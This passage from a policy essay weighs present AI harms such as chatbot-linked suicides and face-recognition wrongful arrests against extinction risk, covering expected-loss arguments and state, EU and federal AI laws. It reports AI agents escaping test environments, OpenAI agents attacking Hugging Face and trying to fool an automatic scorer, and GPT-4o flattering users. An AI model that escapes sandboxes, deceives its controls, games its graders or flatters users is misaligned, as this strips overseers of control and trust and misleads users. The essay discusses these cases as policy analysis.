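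If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to distract ordinary people, because it seldom moves them. The argument that it draws attention from present harms would then apply mainly to officials, donors and researchers. Wealthy donors spent money on these groups for a decade, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't test them.

Trippenbach and colleagues' advice could also produce the reverse problem, in which present harms draw attention from the risk of extinction. They hope that public anger about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce AI's larger risks. But a law that protects teenagers from chatbots may do nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test, and politicians who passed such a law could tell voters that they had dealt with AI.

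## Which harms law and money should address first

A politician with time for only one AI bill may have to choose between protecting teenagers from chatbots and stopping AI agents from escaping their test environments. People who fear extinction usually make such choices by multiplying how bad each harm would be by how likely it is, while people who put present harms first usually ask whom AI has already hurt, who is responsible and what would put it right. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still want different laws.

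### Multiplying losses by probabilities

The expected-loss rule measures a danger by its probability times the number of people it would affect. Suppose one law is certain to save 1,000 lives a year for ten years, or 10,000 in all. Another law would slightly reduce the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people now alive. On this rule, the two laws are equally good if the second cuts that chance by about 1.2 in a million:

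10,000 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0000012

If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, the second law would match the first by removing only about 1/41,000 of that risk. If the chance is 0.38 per cent, the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, it would have to remove about 1/3,100. Someone who follows the rule can therefore put extinction first even if they think it very unlikely.

The sum leaves out future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of humanity, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Anyone who agrees has a further reason to put extinction first.

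But the rule compares laws by their expected benefit, and a law that doesn't change the risk of extinction has a benefit of zero, however terrible extinction would be.

### Objections to the rule

Nobody could measure a 1.2-in-a-million change in the chance of an event that can happen only once, so a campaigner for an AI law can choose almost any figure for the law's effect. It might even increase the danger, for example if a pause in one country let a less careful developer elsewhere catch up.

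A defender of the rule can reply that treating an unmeasured benefit as zero is also a guess. Researchers can measure some steps that might lead to disaster, such as how often AI agents escape from tests and how long their developers take to notice. A law that cut that time from days to minutes would probably reduce the risk, even if nobody could say by how much.

Another objection is that comparing totals leaves out the claims of particular people. Cutting one person's risk of death by 1.2 in a million is worth about as much to them as avoiding one car journey of a few hundred miles. A woman who will die next month without help seems to have a much stronger claim than any one of the 8.2 billion people whose risk would fall by that amount. Some philosophers therefore compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up.

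This objection is strongest when we know who the victims are. If nobody can tell in advance which 10,000 people the first law would save, that law also offers everyone only a small reduction in risk. Most safety rules are like this, including rules for chatbots. The objection is much stronger for someone like Robert Williams, because Detroit owed him for his wrongful arrest regardless of any calculation about other people.

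The rule also seems to justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance of getting it seems worth the wallet. By the same reasoning, a government might have to fund whoever described the biggest catastrophe, however unlikely it was.

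The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that this isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". This is true of the danger as a whole, but a government deciding on a single grant or law needs to know how much difference it would make, and that difference may well be tiny.

A better reply is that people often act sensibly on tiny probabilities. On any one trip, a seat belt has much less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving the driver's life, but it is still worth wearing. Crash records show that seat belts work, whereas the only evidence for the mugger's claim is his word. For most proposals to reduce existential risk, the strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two.

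### "Big bang, low bar"

Price's main argument is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks *Nature*'s editors overlooked this in 2023, when they dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering". The editors could not have had the expertise to be sure enough to dismiss the risk, and leading scientists such as Stuart Russell disagreed with them.

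He compares the warnings about AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in freezing weather because the cold could make rubber seals fail. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, the seals failed and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe per launch, but its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100.

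Price also uses a comparison by the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person would be worse. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction from AI should meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously.

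This is convincing as an argument for investigation. The emergency room's policy makes sense partly because a blood test is cheap and does little harm. The same doctors need much better evidence before they open a patient's chest. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that probability the precaution would remove, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Price is right that a larger *L* justifies action at a smaller *p*. But his principle doesn't give values for *r* or *C*. Investigation has a low cost and helps people estimate the other quantities. A ban on superintelligence could have a very high cost and might achieve little if other countries ignored it.

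Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Suppose advanced AI would save a million people a year through better medicine, and a one-year pause would delay all of those benefits by a year. Under the expected-loss rule, the pause would then be justified only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent might easily believe that it would, since the pause would need to remove only about one part in 400 of that risk. But if they put the risk at 0.01 per cent, they would have to reject the pause, because even removing the whole risk would not be enough.

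Price sometimes goes further than calling for investigation. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. The superforecasters' estimate is 38,000 times higher. Taken literally, Price's limit would stop the development of advanced AI, because nobody could show that the risk was so small. One in 10 million may be a reasonable level at which to start paying attention, but whether to accept a larger risk also depends on what people would give up to avoid it.

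### What the new laws cover

US states have passed separate laws on AI catastrophes and on chatbots. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, deals with catastrophes. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents.

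New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and creates an office to oversee companies. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models.

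Chatbot laws address harms to people like the teenagers whose families are suing OpenAI. California's took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in Oregon and Washington will follow in January 2027. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), all three require companies to tell users in certain circumstances that they aren't talking to a human, and to direct suicidal users to a crisis service. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with such laws by mid-2026, although Arizona's governor vetoed one.

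| Law | Harm it covers | What companies must report | Who can sue to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Serious incidents, within 15 days | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Attorney general |
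| Chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington | Suicide and self-harm, with extra rules for children | Number of users directed to crisis services each year | Private individuals |

The laws about catastrophes set their threshold between the two kinds of harm that critics argue about. Fifty deaths are far fewer than extinction would cause, but far more than the single death in a typical chatbot lawsuit. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so a thousand separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to would not count as a catastrophe.

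SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody, and the disclosed damage was limited. The law could still have required a report if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But it excludes deception in tests that developers designed to produce it. Lawyers could dispute whether that exception covers a hacking test in which the agents tried to fool an automatic scorer.

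The definitions in the chatbot laws also leave gaps. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs", which may include general assistants. Oregon's covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal conversation. A company could argue that a general chatbot such as ChatGPT isn't designed to do all three, although many of the best-known lawsuits involve ChatGPT.

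The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of harm. It bans some uses, such as building face-recognition databases from pictures collected indiscriminately online, and sets rules for software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents, which can include a single death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. European regulators can fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that could mean a fine of $600 million, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

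### Remedies that could help both groups

Liability could help both a bereaved family and a company attacked by somebody else's AI agents. It doesn't require a government to predict which harm will come next, and it gives developers a reason to look for dangers themselves. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, thinks companies could also face criminal charges if they release unsafe AI, according to *Nvidia CEO Says AI Companies Will Be Sued to Death* (Landymore, 2026).

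However, liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It would save society $20 billion on average, so it is worth taking. But a company with only $50 billion to lose would save just $500 million on average, so it does better by skipping the precaution. After an extinction, there would be no court to award damages. Rules that apply before anything goes wrong are therefore more important for existential risk than for wrongful arrests.

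Incident reports can reveal a problem before it becomes a disaster. They would also help supply the missing totals for present harms, if the law required them. From July 2027, California will require chatbot companies to report each year how often they directed users to crisis services. Independent researchers could follow that figure over time, though it won't show how many people the chatbots harmed. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, and the public will get only an anonymized yearly summary. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank about security flaws, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the state is doing anything about them.

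Independent audits have similar potential. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, who may hope for more work the following year. The audits will check only whether a company has followed its own plan for catastrophic risks. An auditor who already has access to a model and its developers could, at little extra cost, also test how the model responds to suicidal users or treats different racial groups.

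Protecting whistleblowers is probably the cheapest of these remedies, since it mostly requires companies to stop punishing them. SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves critical safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's law requires developers to register with the state but doesn't similarly protect employees.

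SB 53's new protections for employees probably wouldn't cover warnings like those OpenAI's staff allegedly gave about GPT-4o's flattery, because the danger was to individual users, one at a time. Other laws might protect these employees, especially if the company was breaking the law. Extending SB 53 to any serious danger to life would help people who worry about chatbots without weakening its protection for people who worry about an AI takeover.

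Reports and audits cost money and may expose a company's secrets, but these drawbacks are small compared with those of a ban, so Price's argument is enough to justify the measures. Reports and audits are also useful even if the risk of extinction turns out to be zero.

### Remedies that divide them

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would go much further. It would ban anyone from developing superintelligence, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

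Casar bases his case for the ban on the summer's break-ins and the weakness of voluntary promises. In Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The release also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all promised to stop or delay development if their models become too dangerous to handle, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises.

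It is hard to define what to ban. The sponsors' summary of the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower standard than the usual definition of superintelligence, and today's best models may already meet it. The bill also targets "precursor characteristics", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to deceive humans as an example. Any chatbot that can write a convincing advertisement for a worthless product arguably has that capacity. Unless the new department interpreted these terms narrowly, the ban would cover products that millions of people already use.

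The ban also divides people who fear superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support it. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. Some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without such a deal.

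The bill would require American diplomats to seek such a deal, but President Trump told the United Nations that month that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

Critics who focus on present harms have reasons both for and against supporting the ban. It would limit the power of companies they distrust. But it wouldn't have spared Angela Lipps her months in jail, because facial recognition software is nowhere near superintelligence. The bill could harm people like her if legislators treated it as a substitute for rules for police.

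Limits on face recognition, by contrast, protect individuals but would do little to prevent a takeover by AI. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to forbid its police and other departments to use the technology. This removes the risk of a false match in a police search, but also removes leads that might solve crimes. The EU's AI Act has a narrower ban, which stops police from scanning faces live in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, but lets them search recorded footage under strict conditions. Someone who fears a takeover by AI has no reason to oppose either rule.

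Design rules for chatbots are similar. Washington will require companies to remind children every hour that a chatbot isn't human, while California and Oregon require a reminder every three hours that also tells children to take a break. In September 2026, two days after Coxon's resignation, California's governor signed further laws. These include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

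Reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person is cheap, but there is little evidence that it prevents suicide, and teenagers who already know this may learn nothing from it. Strict age limits would probably do more to reduce teenagers' use. But they would also cut off any teenagers whom a chatbot was helping, and companies might have to make adults prove their age. Governments could learn more by introducing such rules in stages and comparing what happens to teenagers before and after.

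### When staff have to choose

California passed laws on chatbots and on AI catastrophes within a year of each other, so legislatures can sometimes address both present and catastrophic harms. Covering both may be harder in testing, because fewer people have the skills to test advanced AI. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would still address some present harms, with a team working with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

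There is a reasonable case for this choice. Few people outside the AI companies can test whether an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the work may require secret information. By contrast, two academics tested language models for bias by changing the names on CVs. Britain also has regulators for discrimination and privacy. If each organization does what it does best, the country may get more protection for the same money.

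But those regulators don't automatically get the institute's engineers or its early access to models. If the government gives them no extra money, companies may sell products before anyone tests them for bias. Price worries about "inefficient specialization" of this kind and recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together. The institute could share its access with other regulators, or run a few simple bias tests alongside its security tests. That would take a small share of its time and leave most of its specialists free for work that hardly anyone else can do.

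Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill in Illinois, combines the two more ambitiously. It would require both developers of advanced models and large chatbot companies to publish safety plans, and the attorney general would receive reports of incidents involving either. One office could then notice if the same fault in a model was causing both kinds of harm.

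Common reports could crowd out the rare ones. Based on OpenAI's figures, an estimated 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT. If companies had to report even a small fraction of these cases separately, the office might have no time to study an escaped agent. Companies could instead send yearly totals for common problems, as California's chatbot law requires, and report individual cases only when someone has died or an agent has escaped. Illinois's law SB 315 avoids this problem by covering only catastrophic risk, but it leaves children's safety to other laws.

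### People who refuse to choose

Some writers argue that nobody has to choose between the two concerns. Current Affairs argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes our extinction, so its objection to AI companies' power doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. A person who thinks the risk is 0.01 per cent can still ask why a few executives should decide whether to accept it.

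Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that executives such as Altman and Amodei may support a slowdown for selfish reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. They are right to separate the executives' motives from the question of whether the danger is real. A company that would profit from a rule may still be telling the truth about why people need it, though legislators should check who would gain from the rule's details.

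Price adds that decisions about today's technology can limit people's later options. A country that builds a competent regulator to deal with biased hiring software will have inspectors, legal powers and experience if a more dangerous system appears. But this only helps if the early rules build skills that carry over. Checking whether a website displays a warning to teenagers wouldn't prepare anyone to investigate a thousand agents messaging one another.

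Sanders (2026) tried to turn the combined position into law with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. That law would have to protect workers, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity, so neither group of critics could get its own protections without the other's. The moratorium would also give both groups the support of towns that don't want a data centre nearby.

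It is a blunt way to achieve this, because a data centre used for weather forecasting would have to wait as long as one used to train the next agent. A single law that has to satisfy everybody is also harder to pass. If Congress couldn't agree on what to do about superintelligence, families who wanted protection from chatbots would have to wait until it did.
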